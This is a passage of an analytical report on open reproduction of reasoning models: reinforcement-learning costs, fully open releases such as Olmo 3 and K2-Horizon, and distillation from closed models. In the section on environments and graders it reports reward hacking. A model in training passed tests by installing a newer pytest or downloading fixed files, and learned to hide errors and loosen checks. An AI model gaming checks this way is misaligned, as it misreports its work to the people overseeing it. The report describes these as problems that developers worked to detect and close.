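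The starting scores are also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a well-chosen prompt, which requires no training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, so leaving out the usual request to put the final answer in a box can substantially change the starting score and therefore the reported gain.

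The starting model and the prompt affect the results of training even when the rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with a mathematics instruction. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and rewards.

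Given these findings, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is poor evidence that someone has reproduced DeepSeek's method. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* provides stronger evidence. Its model scored 36.0 on AIME 2025, while the study of 920 traces measured the base model at 8.3 on the same test. That is a gain of about 28 points on new problems, compared with 31 on AIME 2024. The two groups' test settings differed, but not by enough to explain a gain of that size.

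### New abilities or old ones

*Spurious Rewards* is also part of a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already had. In the study of 920 traces, Qwen2.5-32B solved 46.9% of the AIME 2024 problems when given eight tries at each. The three reinforcement-learning runs on the same base model, by DeepSeek and the two groups that followed it, raised its single-try score to between 47% and 50%. The training may therefore have done little more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

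The way GRPO works also supports this conclusion, since it can only reinforce something the model has written at least once. But each round starts from the improved model, so a long run could in principle reach solutions that the base model would almost never find. The AIME scores don't rule this out, and the runs of 2025 were short by later standards.

A good base model matters to an outsider whichever view is right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues applied their recipe to four sizes of Qwen2.5, and the AIME 2024 score rose with model size, from 1.0 at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.5 at 1.5 billion, 17.9 at 7 billion and 48.1 at 32 billion.

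### Larger open runs

Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training software, started with a much larger open base model, Z.ai's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model and then applied reinforcement learning. The company released the weights, recipe, training software and environments.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
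|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 90.8 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own version | 84.6 | 82.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 83.2 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 77.5 |

By its own measurements, Prime Intellect got better results from Z.ai's base model than Z.ai had. The improvement can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because Prime Intellect first fine-tuned the model on about 217 billion tokens, many of them from traces generated by the May version of R1. The finished model beat R1 in mathematics and programming but not on GPQA.

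The whole project used 512 high-end chips for two months, including fine-tuning and trial runs. That is about 740,000 chip-hours, roughly half of what Ai2 used to make Olmo 3 from scratch.

Some of the problems that Prime Intellect had to solve don't exist in fine-tuning. For speed, it used one program to generate answers and another to train on them. Even with identical weights, the two programs gave some tokens noticeably different probabilities, which could crash a run after several days. The company fixed this by ignoring tokens on which the programs disagreed too much. Xiaomi had a different problem with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.02 trillion parameters divided among many "experts", of which only a few handle each token. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that training sent more and more tokens to the same experts. After 20 steps, 22% of the experts in one layer were almost idle,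 compared with 0.5% at the start. Xiaomi solved this by freezing the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts. Once a developer publishes such fixes, other teams can save the time it took to find them.

### Paying for the model's own attempts

Published fixes don't reduce the number of attempts a model has to make, and teams can't share attempts the way they share fine-tuning data. Even a model's own attempts go out of date as it improves, and Prime Intellect discarded any that spanned more than eight versions of the model.

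Lambert writes in Interconnects that generating attempts takes most of the computing. That was true of INTELLECT-3, which used 44 groups of eight chips for generation and 16 for training. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generation took slightly less than half of the cost, at 43.8%, while training took 43.5% and grading 12.7%. A team that copied Xiaomi's code exactly would still have to pay for all three.

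Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Pro's cost was about nine times what DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero and R1 together. In each step, the model made about 25,000 attempts at tasks such as fixing software. The attempts averaged at least 110,000 tokens, so a single step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek's entire set of 800,000 examples contained. Xiaomi's timeline covers 30 steps. If that was the whole run, each step for Pro cost nearly $90,000.

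The spending improved performance. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. The gains carried over to three agent programs that Xiaomi hadn't used in training. In a separate experiment, the average score with those programs rose from about 50% to 66%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published comparable figures for their own models. Xiaomi's figures are therefore the best available guide to what this stage costs near the frontier, but the leading closed developers could be spending far more.

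### Environments and graders

To train an agent, a developer also needs environments for it to work in. For a programming task, each environment includes a working copy of a software project, a description of what to change, tools for editing and running code, and tests that decide whether the change succeeded. Building one is fairly easy, but a large training run needs thousands that give reliable scores.

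Xiaomi made programming tasks from changes published on GitHub, requests from its own employees, written specifications and existing code. It added others from public collections and commercial suppliers. When a task had a known solution, Xiaomi checked eight times that the relevant tests failed without the solution and passed with it. It also had one agent attempt each task four times and another look for solutions that the tests had wrongly accepted or rejected.

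Models also find ways to pass the tests without doing the work, a problem known as reward hacking. When Xiaomi's model had to fix a bug in pytest, a widely used Python tool, it installed a newer version and read the fix there. On other tasks it downloaded the corrected file or looked up the original discussion of the bug. Xiaomi had another agent search the environments for such loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

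Even when they didn't cheat outright, models trained only to pass tests learned to hide errors, loosen checks and add speculative code. Xiaomi therefore used another model as a grader, which compared the successful attempts at each task and gave more credit to the better ones. Another team would need this grader, or one as good, to get the same results from the same tasks.

Developers rarely release all of this, and their private collections of training environments are large. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training an earlier model on about 120,000 programming environments, and Alibaba's *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method meant to produce millions. After reinforcement learning on Alibaba's environments, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from about 32% to 42% on a test of fixing software bugs in several programming languages.

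For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi released about 7,000 tasks with their graders, covering programming, office work, web design and the reproduction of security flaws. It also released its training software and a 9-billion-parameter model to start from, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on MiMo's output. Prime Intellect runs a public hub where contributors had shared more than 500 environments by late 2025, some with thousands of problems.

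Xiaomi's experiments with the small model give some idea of what its tasks can do for others:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After fine-tuning on MiMo's output | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software tasks | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench, office software | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
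| JobBench, workplace tasks | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |

Across the seven public tests that Xiaomi reports, fine-tuning the model to copy a stronger one added 12 points on average and reinforcement learning added another 6, though fine-tuning did not add more on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. A team that used the same tasks without first copying MiMo would probably gain less from them, because a model that scores 5% or 2.6% on a type of task usually succeeds too rarely to learn from its own attempts.

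## Building a comparable model from scratch with open data

Projects such as Sky-T1 and INTELLECT-3 started from other companies' base models, so their costs don't include pretraining. Pretraining Olmo 3, whose base model is the same size as Sky-T1's, took about $2 million of chip time. A few groups train their models from scratch and publish everything, which shows how capable a model outsiders can build with open data and how much it costs.

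### What Olmo 3 took

For Olmo 3, Ai2 cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic PDFs and other text, and drew its pretraining mix from that pool. It trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens of the mix. It then continued training in two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question answering and some reasoning traces, and merged the two models. Next, it trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens, many from long documents, so that it could handle texts of up to 65,000 tokens. Post-training followed. Ai2 developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, where experiments take much less compute, before applying it to the large one.

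Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days on 1,024 chips cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The main pretraining phase took about 977,000 chip-hours. It would have taken about 780,000 at the model's normal training speed, so crashes and slow running wasted roughly a fifth of the chip-hours. Ai2 later made Olmo 3.1 by continuing the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about $226,000 at the same price.

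The $2.75 million doesn't cover salaries, the small experiments, or the computing used to produce the synthetic training data (text written by other models). Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects that the team used millions of chip-hours for synthetic data, on the Frontier supercomputer and donated cloud credits. The 56 days come to 1.4 million chip-hours, so generating the data may have taken more chip-hours than training the model, though the chips weren't all equally fast.

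The finished model was close to the open-weight models of its size, except on knowledge:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, December 2025 | Qwen3 32B, April 2025 | DeepSeek's 32B student, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
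| IFBench, following instructions | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

These are Ai2's own measurements. Closed models were much further ahead. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than two months after Olmo 3.1, scored 89.2 on GPQA, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6 on AIME 2024, about level with the 79.2 that OpenAI's o1 had scored a year earlier.

Olmo 3's base model looked weaker than the finished one. Qwen2.5 32B, which is more than a year older, beat it 64.7 to 61.9 in mathematics, 48.3 to 39.7 in code and 82.2 to 74.5 on multiple-choice science questions. Olmo 3 was clearly ahead only on questions requiring a written answer (79.8 to 68.5).

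### Marin, Nemotron and K2-Horizon

Marin began at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now does most of the work. Marin aims to discover and spread the "process knowledge" behind frontier models (*Project Greenhouse*, 2026), so it also publishes its discussions and failed experiments. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the first goal was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Marin 8B equalled or beat it on 16 of 19 tests. Marin then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on whatever chips were available, with one full-time employee watching over the run. The run became unstable, and Marin had to change the architecture partway through.

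By September 2026 Marin had ten full-time staff and donated computing from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, and had started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. It had also trained a series of smaller models to predict how the large one would turn out, and it published the prediction before the run ended. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that pretraining on 18 trillion tokens finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks ahead of the announced date. The model still needs post-training before anyone can fairly compare it with Kimi or GLM.

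The strongest fully open release so far is probably K2-Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Reuters reported on 3 September 2026 that IFM had released six models with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The report was slightly premature. When Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, checked the next day, access to the linked training data was denied, and the largest model's page listed the data and code as coming later. By November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints. For the later stages, IFM provides only the programs that generate the data, so Olmo 3 is still the more complete release.

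K2-Horizon's largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23.6 billion of them per token. IFM compared it with four models from around the same time: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling. K2-Horizon came first or second on most tests of programming and agents. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using tools, it beat all four and GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model. Its main weakness was expert-level science. These are IFM's own results, but Artificial Analysis also gave the model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than the model's predecessor. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) quotes the post reporting that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 47 in November, though on a changed set of tests.

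NVIDIA's partly open Nemotron 3 Ultra is larger, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, but has done worse against open-weight rivals. In a July table from Poolside (2026), which makes a competing model, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56.4 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 66.0 for MiniMax M3 and 82.5 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna.

Most other fully open models are small. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents one with 16 billion parameters, trained entirely on AMD's chips. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November, presents five with at most 2.7 billion each. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 base models from 17 families, classified 14 as reproducible and the other 27 as open-weight only. The researchers chose which models to audit, so the reproducible share of all open models may not be about a third.

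### The lag behind open-weight models

K2-Horizon came out less than three months after GLM-5.2, which Lambert dates to June 2026, and roughly matched it on agent and programming tests. Three months is therefore a plausible low estimate of how far fully open models trail open-weight ones. The estimate favors fully open models, because IFM chose the tests and left Kimi K3 out of its main comparison.

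Marin estimates a much longer lag for its own work. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Marin's Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters and 2 billion active, nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Marin tested it on a fixed set of benchmarks and found it about as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025. The estimate is believable because a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own lag. Olmo 3.1 falls in between. It took eight months to roughly match Qwen3 32B and was still ten points behind on GPQA.

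The estimates for Snowball and Olmo compare models of similar size. Much larger open-weight models were available then, so both were further behind the best open-weight model than the estimates suggest. Only K2-Horizon was close to the best open-weight model. If it was three months behind open-weight models, and those were four to six months behind closed ones, it was seven to nine months behind the closed frontier, at least on the kinds of task where it does well.

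### The compute barrier

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. So

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

For Olmo 3's main phase, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The chip time cost $1.95 million, or about $1.85 million per 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, would cost $6.1 million to train, close to the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

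| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Chip cost at Olmo 3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2 million |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $4.5 million |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $4.6 million |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $8.5 million |
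| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $12 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $12 million |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 12.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $23 million |

The cost in the Kimi K3 row is calculated as if Moonshot used as many tokens as NVIDIA. If it used twice as many, the cost would double. Models that activate only some of their parameters can also cost more per operation, because they keep the chips less busy. Marin's first large model of this kind should have been 6.7 times cheaper to train than with its older recipe, but the actual speedup was 3.6 times. A similar loss would raise K3's cost to about $43 million.

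On these assumptions, K3 took about twice as much computing as Apertus, a Swiss public project and the largest fully open run in the table, and five times as much as K2-Horizon's largest model. The gap is smaller than one might expect, but it still amounts to tens of millions of dollars for a single run. Arcee, an American start-up, spent roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital it had raised, on an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. It used 2,048 chips for 33 days, which works out at about $12 per chip-hour. The chips were newer than Ai2's, but the $20 million probably covers more than the final run.

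### Why fully open models trail

Compute explains part of the lag. Qwen3 32B trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3, which could easily account for its lead on GPQA. But more compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. Apertus used nearly six times as much compute as Olmo 3, yet its base model scored 39.7 in mathematics, compared with 61.9 for Olmo 3. K2-Horizon's largest model beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on Toolathlon with about a third of the compute. IFM also trained two mid-sized models on the same 22 trillion tokens, and the one with a seventh of the active parameters came within 1.2 to 3.7 points of the other on four standard tests.

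Text that can't legally be shared seems to matter less, at least for pretraining. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes Soofi S, which was built mostly from public collections by NVIDIA, Ai2 and others, but also used a commercially licensed German corpus that its developers can't share. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that every dataset behind the new version of Apertus is public. K2-Horizon relied heavily on synthetic text, about 10 trillion tokens of it, and still came close to the open-weight frontier. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the restricted text.

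Data for reinforcement learning is scarcer. Feuer writes that very little good data is public and that the open training software is immature. Other young companies buy private datasets from brokers and hire large teams to build their own software. Since Snowball was the first Marin model to get serious post-training, inexperience may also explain some of its lag.

Staff matter too, because large runs go wrong in ways that published code doesn't prevent. During the pretraining of K2-Horizon's largest model, the training loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. IFM's system restarted the run from the last checkpoint, but the run usually failed again at nearly the same step. Going back 3,500 steps got past the problem, but more jumps followed, and the system restarted from one later checkpoint more than forty times before going back to an earlier one worked. Marin's experience suggests that good preparation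 can replace some of this labour. Ten people ran the 535-billion-parameter model without setting up a pager system for on-call staff. The Olmo 3 paper, by comparison, has more than 60 authors.

A late start is the weakest explanation. IFM was founded in May 2025 and has come closer to the open-weight frontier than Ai2, which announced its OLMo project in 2023. Starting later can even help, because a project can use designs that others have published. IFM took the basic dimensions of three of its models from Qwen3, and the design of its two sparse models follows DeepSeek's. But a project that waits for others to publish their designs will usually be somewhat behind them.

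Most likely, a group's computing budget determines whether it can attempt a large model at all, and its choice of data and the quality of its post-training determine much of how well the model performs.

### The falling price of an old capability

A model that only a large company can afford to train today becomes much cheaper to match later. In 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then graduate students, rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that training the original took a week on 32 chips and cost $43,000. In January 2026 his open project nanochat matched GPT-2's average score on a set of standard tests after about three hours of training on eight chips, for about $73. By his estimate, then, the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 per year.

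Much of that came from hardware. Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24, a factor of about 220, but the new chips are on paper about eight times as fast. Better methods and data therefore account for a factor of roughly 28, or 1.6 per year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the rate for large models may be quite different.

Published estimates of the yearly gain for larger models vary enormously. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to predict text equally well halves about every eight months, which is a gain of nearly 3 times a year. Later work from Epoch, based on benchmark scores, gives about 6 times. Aaron Scher, writing on the forum LessWrong in late 2025, looked at how much less computing later models need to match a level that others have already reached, and got 16 to 60 times. If a run costs $100 million today and chip prices stay the same, matching it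 would cost:

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time until it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | 2.7 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | 1.7 years |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 1.1 years |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 9 months |

Scher's measure is the closest to what replication involves, because a developer catching up can use other people's methods, data and models. Its upper end is hard to believe over two years, because $28,000 at Ai2's prices buys 14,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase. A more modest example is Marin's Snowball, whose base model used a tenth of the computing of Marin 32B, a model roughly a year older, and beat it on the tests Marin had used to launch the older model. But Marin 32B's training run had problems, which made it easier to beat, and much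 of the saving came from switching to sparse models, which Marin can do only once.

K2-Horizon's short lag seems to support the higher estimates. Its largest model cost about $4.5 million by the rule above and was perhaps seven to nine months behind closed models, whose developers can spend far more. But that figure excludes the computing used to generate its 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text and the cost of building the models that generated it.

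## Distillation from closed models and how much of the catch-up it explains

Developers usually acknowledge building on published weights or data, but they have reason to keep quiet about training on a closed model's answers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Most public information about this kind of distillation therefore comes from those two companies. They compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

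### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it was looking at evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models over the previous year, according to Antena 3's *Anthropic acuză trei unicorni tech din China că au „distilat” ilegal capabilități*, which follows CNN's reporting. OpenAI attributed DeepSeek's rapid progress to continuing efforts to free-ride on American developers' work.

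Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) between three Chinese companies and Claude. The companies mostly sought Claude's abilities in programming, tool use and agentic work. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, one of the three, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven companies and gave counts for five of them.

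| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
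| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them Alibaba's. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times puts the total at more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. The counts can't be used to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's count works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's to about 250,000. Some of the increase since February may also come from better detection by Anthropic.

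On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked the core of it to people associated with Moonshot. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the activity began on 1 July, jumped to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the busiest days came too late to have contributed much to K3.

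### Replies and outside evidence

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the improvement came from changes to the model's architecture, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's accusations by late February. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions about Anthropic's first report when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters in October or November.

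The Chinese government rejects the accusations, mostly by defending distillation as a standard technique, as its officials did when they met their American counterparts in Chengdu in July. The officials were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation widely accepted in the industry. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that an American company, Thinking Machines, also did this, using Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

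The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, published in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Chinese developers therefore openly report training on the output of American models. But the projects in these papers are modest, and the papers don't show how much American output went into Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's main models.

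The Economist reports that Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This may come from chatbot text on the web; DeepSeek found OpenAI's answers among the pages it had collected for V3. A developer might also have used an open-weight teacher that someone else had distilled from Claude. Anthropic's September report suggests that Moonshot and DeepSeek also silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If that is right, some of the "Kimi" answers that sounded like Claude were Claude's, and only tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

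According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would settle the most recent allegations. The evidence overall leaves little doubt that large Chinese developers train on the outputs of closed American models, but the estimates of how much they do so depend on Anthropic's own claims.

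### From exchanges to training data

In Interconnects, Lambert converted the February exchange counts into tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, most of it MiniMax's. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks a set ten times that size would be very reasonable. So volumes on this scale could have meaningfully improved a model's post-training. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

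The same conversion, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, turns September's 190 million exchanges into 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens. The upper figure is four fifths of Ai2's entire pretraining mix for Olmo 3, and nobody is likely to have fine-tuned on that much. An agent typically sends a new request after each command it runs, and each request repeats the conversation so far, so a single programming task can produce dozens of exchanges containing largely the same text.

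Many exchanges also never become training text. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and in most of them Claude cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. About 770,000 passed through the cleaning program. If each of those was a separate trace, Zhipu ended up with roughly as many examples as the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for its student models. Xiaomi had Claude judge answers and turn long conversations into cleaner ones, and Alibaba used it to help write the software for developing its models. Lambert describes most distillation this way, with a developer using many tokens to get a few good ones.

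Even when text does reach the student, the gains don't grow in proportion to the amount. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's gain from R1's traces came from the first 920. A developer without its own training data for a skill may gain a lot from a small purchase, as Lambert says, but one that already has good data may gain almost nothing from a large one, or even make its model worse. This may be why the counts don't predict which company does best. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot in the same three months, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model.

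The counts also leave out use that Anthropic didn't detect, use of other companies' models, and conversations that developers bought from data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

Sources disagree about whether distillation matters more or less now that developers spend so much on reinforcement learning. Lambert expects it to matter less, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which a teacher can't supply. The Economist reports that American companies now use over half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and concludes that copying lets a developer skip a larger amount of expensive work than before. The experiments with R1's traces partly support this conclusion, since Qwen2.5-32B gained much more from training on the traces than from reinforcement learning of its own. A developer that wants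 to surpass its teacher still has to pay for its own reinforcement learning, but a closed model can help with it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, Alibaba used it to develop environments, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programmers' working environments from recorded sessions. This help is limited because generating the model's own attempts cost Xiaomi far more than grading did.

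### Estimates of the effect on the lag

Anthropic has claimed since February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't precisely quantify them. In September Anthropic said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It gave no scores, so outsiders can't check how large the gain was or whether a model that already had good post-training would also have improved.

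The Economist puts the current lag at three to six months and quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that it could almost double without distillation. If so, distillation shortens the lag by a little under three to six months. The article doesn't explain how Khan arrived at his estimate.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar ratio but a different cause. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. Following closely includes distillation, copying American companies' proven efficiency improvements, buying the same training environments later at a lower price, reading the companies' blog posts, hearing their ideas at parties and stealing their secrets. If losing all of these would double the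 lag, losing distillation alone could nearly double it only if the others contribute very little. That seems unlikely, since teams working on GRPO, for example, learned so much from one another's papers and code.

Officials and developers also disagree about how much of the catch-up distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

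Lambert is the most sceptical of those who have looked at the numbers. He doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, and doubts even more that anyone can measure its effect in months. But he was writing about the February figures. By July, DeepSeek was making more than five times as many requests every day as Anthropic had previously attributed to it in total, so at least his remark that DeepSeek's use was negligible needs revising.

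Some of the disagreement may be about whether the catch-up is in benchmark scores or in real work. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance but appear comparable on "select benchmarks". If so, distillation explains more of the catch-up on public tests than on real work, and removing it would affect the published lag most. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks the memo's claim was true until a few months before it was issued but no longer held consistently, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

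The effect of losing distillation also depends on how many teachers a developer loses. A developer that loses only Claude can switch to GPT, Gemini or an open-weight model, so it loses just the difference between Claude and the next best teacher. Losing every stronger teacher would set it back far more. Khan's estimate presumably assumes that larger loss, but a single company's defences can cut off only its own models. On present evidence, a contribution of a few months seems more likely than either a negligible one or a full doubling, but no published calculation rules out those extremes.

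### Whether a steady lag shows dependence

Several writers infer from how long Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones that they depend on American models. AI Under Heaven says Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after each new American model. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that China is using every avenue available to stay six to eight months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months and adds that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The reasoning is that a follower with so much less computing power should be falling further behind unless it is learning from the leader.

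The steadiness by itself proves little. Suppose closed models gain *a* points a year on some scale. Open models gain *b* points a year through their own work, plus *k* points for every point by which they trail, because a stronger model gives them more to learn from. The gap stops changing when

gap = (*a* − *b*) / *k*.

If *a* is 15, *b* is 7 and *k* is 1, the gap settles at 8 points, and 8 of the 15 points that open models gain each year come from following closed ones. But if open models gain 15 points a year on their own, an 8-point gap will also stay constant. The two cases look identical until closed models speed up or slow down. If closed models slowed to 11 points a year, the gap would settle at 4 points in the first case, but open models would catch up after two years in the second. Nobody has yet seen a slowdown long enough to distinguish the two cases.

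The size of the lag is somewhat better evidence. If the computing needed to match an old model falls by a constant factor each year, a follower with less computing has to wait

years = log(computing ratio) / log(yearly factor).

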